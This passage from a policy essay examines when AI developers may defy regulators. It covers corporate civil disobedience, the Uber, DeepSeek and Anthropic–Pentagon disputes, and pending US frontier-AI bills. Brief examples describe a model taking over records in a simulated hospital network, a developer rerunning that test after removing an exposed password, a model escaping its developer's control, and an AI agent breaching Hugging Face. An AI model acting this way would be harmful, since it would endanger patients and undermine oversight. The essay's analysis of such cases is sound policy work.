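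| Response | Openness | Last resort | Acceptance of consequences | Respect for others' rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance under protest | Open | Not needed, since it is lawful | Bears the lost sales | Leaves would-be users without the model |
| Withdrawal from the market | Usually open | Not needed, since it is lawful | Gives up the market | Can harm customers who depend on the model |
| Conscientious refusal | Known to the authorities | Not always needed | Accepts any penalty | Usually good when the developer declines to act |
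| Civil disobedience | Public | Normally needed | Accepts prosecution | Poor if it releases a dangerous model |
| Concealed evasion | Hidden | Rarely met by a company | Avoids penalties | Poor, because victims get no warning |

### Can a company be conscientious?

American corporate law gives companies little room to break the law on principle. *Corporate Disobedience* (Pollman, 2019) explains that companies can be chartered only for lawful activity, and that courts treat intentional violations of the law as a breach of the directors' duties of good faith and loyalty. Larkfield's directors would therefore breach their duties to the company if they knowingly approved an illegal release, even a profitable one. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) warns that some US jurisdictions are weakening these obligations.

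The duty is also hard to enforce. Pollman points out that the right to enforce it belongs to shareholders, who may be badly placed to monitor the company and have an interest in its profits. She doesn't think all corporate disobedience is bad. Her examples include technology companies that refused government orders for help to protect their users' privacy, and a cereal maker that put health claims about fibre on its boxes against the rules. Some of these disputes led to better laws. She suggests judging such cases by whether the company acted openly, whether it was trying to change the law or reacting to enforcement, whether it was run for profit, and whether it was public or private.

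Ripken (2024) makes a stronger case for companies in *Corporate Civil Disobedience*. She argues that if the purpose of civil disobedience is to expose injustice, start a public debate and bring about reform, a company can arguably do this as well as a person can. Companies have sometimes taken risks for a good cause. For example, a few small hotels and restaurants in Atlanta defied segregation during the civil rights movement, and they lost customers and faced pickets as a result.

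A later article with almost the same title, *Corporate civil disobedience* (2025), replies that large companies are poor candidates for civil disobedience. Their managers can decide to break the law without asking the employees, customers and neighbours who may suffer for it. Disobedience of this kind is also traditionally a tool for people with little power, and large companies already have plenty of ways to influence politics. The article is more sympathetic to small businesses, whose owners bear the losses themselves, and to companies resisting a government that is dismantling democracy.

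Rawls gives another reason to expect more of frontier developers. He thought that people who are well placed to use the political system, and have done so, have a special obligation to their fellow citizens to uphold it. A company whose executives can meet cabinet secretaries has options that a persecuted minority lacks.

The profit motive is the most obvious difficulty. In 2015 the writer Charles Murray urged American companies to break regulations that they considered "pointless, stupid or tyrannical". He called this civil disobedience. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Corporate Crime Is Not ‘Civil Disobedience’* rejected that description as a profound misunderstanding. Murray also proposed treating regulation as an insurable hazard, with a fund to pay companies' fines. Companies would then avoid the penalty that is supposed to show a lawbreaker is sincere.

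A company can profit from disobeying even when it pays its own fines. Suppose Larkfield earns $40 million from a forbidden model and pays a $10 million penalty. It is still $30 million better off, so paying the penalty doesn't show why it disobeyed. Outsiders would have more reason to think Larkfield was sincere if it had promised beforehand to give away its earnings from the release. Profit doesn't prove insincerity, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that oppressed groups have a lot to gain from their own protests, and people don't think less of them for it. But a company that makes money by disobeying needs other evidence of its good faith, and that evidence still wouldn't show that its model was safe.

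### Deploying and declining

A developer's motives matter less when its refusal puts nobody at risk. If Larkfield releases a model against an order, it exposes people to a danger they haven't accepted and that a public body has tried to protect them from. If it refuses to release a model or to remove a safeguard, it usually leaves other people no worse off than before. Larkfield can normally correct a mistaken refusal by deploying later, but it may be unable to undo a mistaken deployment.

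This asymmetry supports a strong presumption against defying a ban and a much weaker one against declining to act. It also makes things easier for a developer that thinks its regulator is too lax, because the developer can leave its licence unused.

But the asymmetry depends on what happens to people who don't get the model. Suppose criminals already have a powerful model of their own and are using it against hospitals, and Larkfield's model is the best available tool for finding the flaws before they do. The agency has banned any access outside the company. Larkfield estimates what each option would do over the next month:

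| Option | Attacks prevented | Attacks enabled | Net attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model in house, scan hospital software and send out repairs (lawful) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Give the model to vetted hospital security teams (illegal) | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Release it to the public (illegal) | 40 | 10 | 30 |

By its own figures, Larkfield can prevent 20 attacks without breaking any rule, and the illegal options would prevent only 9 or 10 more. Those figures wouldn't support a claim that it has to break the law to stop 40 attacks. Public release is barely better than limited access, and it would be worse if it enabled two more attacks than Larkfield estimates. Larkfield and the agency disagree about those estimates, so Larkfield can't safely rely on such a small difference.

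One of the 9 extra attacks may still shut down an intensive care unit. It would be hard to blame a developer that gave a hospital emergency access for a few hours when an attack was under way and the developer could not reach anyone at the agency.

The developer would have to be able to switch the access off, tell the agency immediately what it had done, and accept any penalty. If officials had considered the emergency and still said no, Larkfield should comply, because it would then be overruling the agency's answer instead of acting without one.

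A ban can also hinder repairs. Rozenshtein observed that export controls on a model's weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. If a foreign engineer at Larkfield were fixing a security hole when such an order arrived, letting her finish would break the order but make everyone safer. Larkfield should ask for permission first, but a narrow, open breach like this is the easiest kind to defend.

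Lawful withdrawal can be dangerous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joseph Raz's example of a legal strike by ambulance workers, which may do far more harm than a minor act of vandalism. If hospitals depend on Larkfield's model, switching it off overnight to protest a new rule would leave them worse off than if they had never used it. Larkfield may leave the market, but it owes the hospitals enough notice to find a replacement.

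### Uber in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with a person behind the wheel. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. Twenty companies already had one, and applying cost $150. Uber argued that the rule covered only cars that could drive without anyone monitoring them, and that its own cars still needed monitoring.

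The state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Uber the same day to stop, but the company carried on for a week. On 21 December the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber took them off the road and sent them to Arizona, whose governor had welcomed the company.

Uber acted openly, and its reading of the rule was at least arguable. But it couldn't claim to be acting as a last resort, because it could have applied for the permit while disputing that it needed one. It also exposed pedestrians and cyclists to risks they hadn't agreed to take. On the first day, one of its cars ran a red light. Uber blamed the human driver, but the New York Times later reported that the car had been driving itself.

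*Corporate Nullification* (2015) had already used Uber as an example of a business that decides to flout the law. The state won fairly quickly in this case because it could cancel the cars' registrations without first winning a lawsuit. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017.

Uber's move to Arizona was lawful, but in March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that the software didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight. California's permit requirement might not have prevented the death, but the case shows how a company can escape a regulator by moving the risk to people elsewhere.

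### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected, from what sources, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores.

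DeepSeek's objection that the Garante lacked jurisdiction was weak. EU data protection law covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they have no office there, and Italians had been downloading DeepSeek's app.

It is hard to call this conscientious refusal, since DeepSeek appealed to no moral principle. Nor did DeepSeek simply withdraw, since a company can leave a market and still answer questions about the data it has already collected. The Garante could restrict the service, but it couldn't recall the copies of DeepSeek's open models that people had already downloaded. DeepSeek later cooperated more with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised to warn users more clearly that its models can produce false information.

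### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good example of a developer declining to remove safeguards, but because the demand came from a customer, it is weak evidence about when a developer may defy a safety regulator. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). By Anthropic's account, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction on the Pentagon's use of Claude except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

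No law required Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, so its refusal wasn't disobedience. The company refused openly, gave up a valuable customer, and lost much more than the contract. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says the supply-chain designations that followed, which barred contractors from using its products in Pentagon work, have cost it billions of dollars in business.

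The courts split partly because the two designations rest on different statutes. The statute before the California court defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August the judge held that this definition didn't cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. The statute before the appeals court in Washington refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September two of the three judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

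The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance.

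Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove its safeguards, but they disagreed about what the government may do to a company that keeps them. Under the Washington ruling, a developer can still refuse, but it may lose the business of every contractor that uses its models for Pentagon work. A small company that depended on those customers might have to remove its safeguards to stay in business.

The Pentagon also had a safety argument. The majority accepted its worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, and that people could die as a result. Keeping a safeguard can therefore cause harm. But the danger is much smaller if the developer states its limits before the customer relies on the model, because the customer can then choose another supplier. Anthropic stated its two limits openly. A company that kept them secret until a military operation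 had begun would have been much harder to defend.

### Employees who dissent

An engineer who disagrees with her company has less power than the company and often more to lose. She can object internally, refuse a task, resign, or give information to someone outside the company. Objections work best when many people make them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

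An employee who resigns stops doing work she considers wrong, but the company loses an internal critic and may demand her silence. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such demands after they became public. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up the shares is the kind of evidence of sincerity that Brownlee looks for, and a profitable company can rarely offer it.

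Most American states let an employee sue if her employer fires her for refusing to commit a crime. This would probably protect a Larkfield engineer who refused an order to switch on a model in criminal violation of a ban. It usually wouldn't protect her if she refused to work on a model that the agency had approved.

An employee may still be able to report the danger. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. That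 law's protection for going to the press applies mainly when official reports have led to no adequate action or when the public faces an imminent danger. The rule resembles Rawls's last-resort condition, with an exception for emergencies.

An employee who thinks the regulator was too lax should first find out what it knew. If Larkfield hid a bad test result, the regulator may change its mind once it sees the evidence. If the regulator saw the result and approved the model anyway, her disagreement is with a public body, and she can take it to legislators or, where the law allows, to the public. She should leave out details that would help an attacker.

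Suppose instead that the agency has blocked the model, Larkfield has complied, and the engineer thinks both are wrong. She might be justified in publishing a memo showing that officials tested the wrong version, even if this broke a confidentiality agreement, because the agency could then correct the mistake. But publishing the model's weights would impose her judgement on everyone, and neither she nor Larkfield could take them back.

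## How pending US bills divide the decision, the deadline and the appeal

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Its members had drafted at least five bills to deal with dangerous models, and Anthropic was circulating its own draft. These proposals differ on who may stop a model, whether the developer needs permission first, and what happens when the regulator is slow.

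None of the six bills is close to becoming law. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, Lau and colleagues report. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and President Trump, who could veto any of them, has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation.

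### The six proposals

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise due process, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline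 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The revision would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one does, whereas the July bill would have displaced many of them. Hashim and colleagues consider the revision the least prescriptive of the three newest bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

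The American AI Security Act comes from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) dates it to 18 September. Its most unusual feature is deemed approval, which treats permission as granted if the regulator misses its deadline.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before January.

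Anthropic's draft AI safety bill became public in October, when Politico obtained a copy. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

In the tables below, "not reported" means that the sponsors' announcements and press accounts don't settle the point, though the bill's own text may. "Probably" marks an inference from how the scheme works.

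| Proposal | Who decides | Test for blocking | Who has to prove it | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Not reported | Probably the developer, as applicant | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger in an emergency | Not reported | Civil penalties, amount not reported |
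| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Probably the department | Fines, amount not reported |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| American AI Security Act | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A reported incident; any further test not reported | Probably the department | Up to $20 million a day |
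| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger on the same scale as in FRONTIER, from three listed causes | Commerce Department | Probably contempt of court |

| Proposal | Time limit | If the regulator is silent | During a challenge | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Not reported | Probably no release | Not reported | Not reported |
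| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | About 45 days for a provisional order, then up to 90, renewable | Probably stays available | Not reported | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| American AI Security Act | A deadline, length not reported | Approval counts as granted | Not reported | Not reported |
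| AI Kill Switch Act | Not reported | Probably stays available | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | 72 hours for an evaluator's warning; none reported for the judge | Stays available | Available until the judge rules; the order then probably binds | Probably the federal appeals court in Washington |

If a bill doesn't mention appeals, the general federal rules on judicial review and stays usually apply, but Congress can change any of them in the statute. A sponsor's promise of due process therefore means little to a developer until the bill's text specifies the rules.

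### Private verifiers or government testers

MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave most of the testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers. Under the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license an organisation only after finding it independent of the AI industry and its methods adequate. A licensed organisation would check whether the developer had controlled a model's risks well enough that its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both.

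The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the organisation had verified failed this standard. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier would therefore have a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many. It could lose its business by passing one dangerous model, but the bill doesn't list being too strict as a ground for losing a licence. The FDA faces a similar temptation to be overcautious. If developers could choose their verifier, they would favour lenient ones, which would create the opposite bias, but the two biases might not cancel out.

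Supporters of private verifiers argue that good tests don't exist yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about an earlier draft, gives this as the main reason not to just pay CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to do the testing. It argues that methods will need constant rebuilding and that several organisations may find better ones than a single agency would. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

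There may be too few developers for such a market. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its critique of another proposal, and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent. A verifier that upset one of five possible customers would lose a fifth of its market. The trade group NetChoice worries that audits and data-sharing could expose companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The SAFE AI Act would not remove that risk, because its government evaluators would work inside the companies.

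Competition among private firms seems most useful for inventing tests. It is a weaker basis for authority, because a developer has little reason to accept a mistaken finding from a firm it could have replaced with a more lenient one. The bills partly address this problem by leaving the final decision to a public official.

### Prior approval or a power to halt

If officials do nothing, a licensing system keeps a new model off the market, while a power to halt leaves it on sale. For Larkfield, the difference matters most when the agency is undecided. It would have to persuade officials to approve the model under MONITOR, but could keep selling it under the Kill Switch Act until they ordered a halt.

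Maloy argues for checking models early, saying companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and its allies likewise asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally. They also wanted the government to set the standards, because companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Schiff argues that voluntary restraint fails because of "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, in which careful companies fall behind careless ones (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

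Schiff's point supports a common rule, which need not be a licence. A stronger reason for prior approval is that an order to halt is nearly useless once people have downloaded a model's files.

How long prior approval delays a release depends on how many models the agency can review. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that an approval requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Suppose developers submit three models a month and the agency can review two. After six months, six models are waiting, and a new submission will take about three months to clear review. That is almost twice the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. Larkfield could therefore lose its lead while waiting, even if no one at the agency disagreed with it.

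A power to halt avoids the queue but may come too late, or may not apply. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

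The bill's financial threshold could create another gap, depending on how "system" is defined. The bill covers an operator that offers a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. If "system" means a single model, a newly released model would fall outside the bill because it has no revenue from the previous year. Fable 5, for example, had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department acted. If "system" means a company's whole line of models, the problem mostly disappears.

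The SAFE AI Act would eventually combine both approaches. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Until then, officials could stop a model in an emergency but would have few of the new standards and tests to help them decide when to do so. If each leading model kept its lead for seven weeks, about eleven could lead the field in those 18 months.

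### An agency's order or a judge's

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of 4 June gave no agency a veto over releases, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out. If a verifier thought a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The bill they introduced on 23 July let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model directly. According to the legislative summary site PolicyRisk, a provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, and a final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed.

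Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide whether to shut down a model. A shutdown would require a foreseeable and imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce officials couldn't shut down a model themselves even if they were sure it met this test, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Suppose Larkfield launches a model while an outside evaluator is still testing it. On launch day, the model takes over the patient records in a simulated hospital network in 6 of 20 attempts. Larkfield finds an administrator's password in an unencrypted text file in the simulation, removes the file and reruns the test. This time the model succeeds in only 1 of 20 attempts. The evaluator replies that real hospitals also leave passwords exposed.

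The timetable below assumes that the evaluator reports on day 3, the Commerce Department acts the next day, and the judge takes 17 days to rule, as the California judge did when Anthropic asked for an injunction against the Pentagon.

| Day | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator gets its result | The evaluator gets its result |
| 3 | The evaluator warns the department | The evaluator warns the department, on the last day allowed |
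| 4 | The Secretary issues a provisional order and Larkfield takes the model offline | The department applies to a judge and the model stays online |
| 10 | Larkfield sends its rerun to the department | Larkfield sends its rerun to the judge |
| 21 | The model is still offline, unless the Secretary has relented | The judge suspends the model or rejects the application |
| 49 | The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has issued a final one | Any suspension lasts as long as the judge's order provides |
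| 139 | A final order issued on day 49 expires, unless the Secretary renews it | Any suspension lasts as long as the judge's order provides |

If the evaluator is right, hospitals face 17 more days of danger under Anthropic's draft. If Larkfield is right, it loses at least those 17 days under the July bill, and its model could still be offline on day 49, when a typical leading model would be losing its lead. Larkfield could sue, but its request for a stay might take weeks too. The gap between the two systems would shrink if the judge could issue a temporary restraining order on day 4 or 5, as federal judges ordinarily can in an emergency.

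The choice of decision-maker also affects who wins. The evaluator's test shows that the model can break into a badly run hospital, but not that anyone is about to make it do so. A judge deciding afresh might therefore reject the application even if the test was sound. The July bill also requires a "present or impending" risk, but the Secretary would first decide whether the risk meets that standard, and a reviewing court would probably defer to the department on the facts.

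Larkfield might argue that a rival's public model can do the same, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. The July bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. The department could cite that limit to reject a comparison with a rival's model. But the bill also counts help with a cyber weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", and Larkfield could argue that a rival's model makes it available.

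In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says the company's draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. He is right that the government can act quickly now, since the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within hours in June. The legal comparison is less certain, because nobody knows whether the June order was lawful. It's also unclear whether the draft would have stopped that order, which formally restricted only foreigners' access.

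Anthropic's list of causes also omits chemical weapons, so it would not cover a model that helped a terrorist kill more than 50 people with nerve gas. The July FRONTIER bill covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well.

One argument for having a judge decide is that Larkfield would get a hearing from someone outside the government before it lost its customers. The department would also have to produce its evidence, which it never did publicly for Fable 5. A president who wanted to punish a developer would have to convince a court that a product thousands of people enjoyed using was catastrophic. A court's order would also bind Larkfield more firmly than an official's letter, as the Birmingham ministers found.

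Congress could combine the two by allowing the Secretary to suspend a model for 10 days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. In the example, the model would go offline on day 4 and return on day 14 unless the judge found enough evidence to keep it off. A baseless order would still hurt the developer, but for 10 days instead of 45, and hospitals would be protected while the judge read the tests.

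### Approval by default

Under deemed approval, the developer can go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond by the deadline. Larkfield can plan its launch, and an official who dislikes the model can't block it by ignoring the application. She has to refuse approval and give reasons, and Larkfield can then appeal the refusal.

American drug law once worked this way. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. A busier or more timid reviewer might have let the deadline pass. The 1962 reforms replaced this rule with one that required the FDA to approve a drug before a company could sell it.

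An overloaded AI agency could fail in the same way. In the worked example of error costs, developers would want to release 88 safe models and 3 dangerous ones. Releasing them all unreviewed does less harm than keeping them all off the market, unless a dangerous release does more than about 29 times as much harm as withholding a safe model. But the alternative is usually a delay of some weeks rather than a ban, and a delay does much less harm. Approval by default is therefore hard to defend for models that might help someone attack a hospital. It makes more sense for a minor update to a model the agency has already examined.

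A deadline may also lead the agency to refuse a model it hasn't finished testing, just to meet the deadline, or to approve one in a hurry. A developer may hand in 4,000 pages a week before the decision is due. The usual remedy is to start the clock only when the application is complete and stop it while the developer answers questions. But the regulator can then delay the decision by asking more questions. If the limit is 60 days and the agency asks three questions that each stop the clock for 20 days, Larkfield waits 120 days. The statute could allow only one such pause and let a judge decide whether an application is complete.

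US merger law has a milder version. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If the authorities do nothing, the companies may go ahead, but the government can still sue later. An AI law could let Larkfield launch after the deadline while allowing the agency to halt the model later. It could also limit such launches to vetted customers, so that a model never became available to everyone just because the agency hadn't responded.

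Approval by default has a moral weakness as well. The case for accepting a regulator's mistakes was that someone impartial had judged the risk on behalf of the people exposed to it. When the deadline passes without a decision, nobody has made that judgment. Larkfield may lawfully release the model, but it can't tell a hospital that a public body found the danger acceptable. A developer with doubts about its own model should give them more weight after a default approval than after a real one.

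### When a developer drafts the law

Anthropic would have to obey the law it drafted, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* observes. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales to an official's order in June and has since sold shares to the public. A bill that replaced such orders with court hearings, set a high threshold for blocking and let developers pay their own evaluators would suit the company very well. Evaluators' pay couldn't depend on their findings, but a developer could decline to rehire a strict evaluator.

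Anthropic told AFP that its proposal gives the government "the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

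Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make its proposal wrong. The company knows better than most how an unexplained order affects a developer, and a hearing before a judge would protect its rivals as much as itself. The framework behind the draft also exempts developers that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research, an exemption that a company trying to burden small competitors with paperwork would be unlikely to include.

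Other provisions are harder to explain by fairness alone. A judge's approval already protects developers from arbitrary orders, so the draft didn't also need to leave out chemical weapons or override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Its draft is consistent with that position only if the draft counts as a strong law, and critics say it doesn't.

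Amodei has since asked for more than the October draft reportedly contained. In an essay of 30 November, he called for auditors to have access similar to that of employees, and for limits on how fast models can improve themselves. He also wants Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The SAFE AI Act comes closer to these proposals than Anthropic's draft does, since it would let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on the growth of their models' capabilities.

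A fixed waiting period is also unusually hard to dispute. Officials wouldn't have to judge any particular model, so Larkfield couldn't complain that they had misread a test, and its competitors would have to wait too. But the same 60 days would apply to harmless and dangerous models, and someone would still have to decide afterward whether the model was safe to use.
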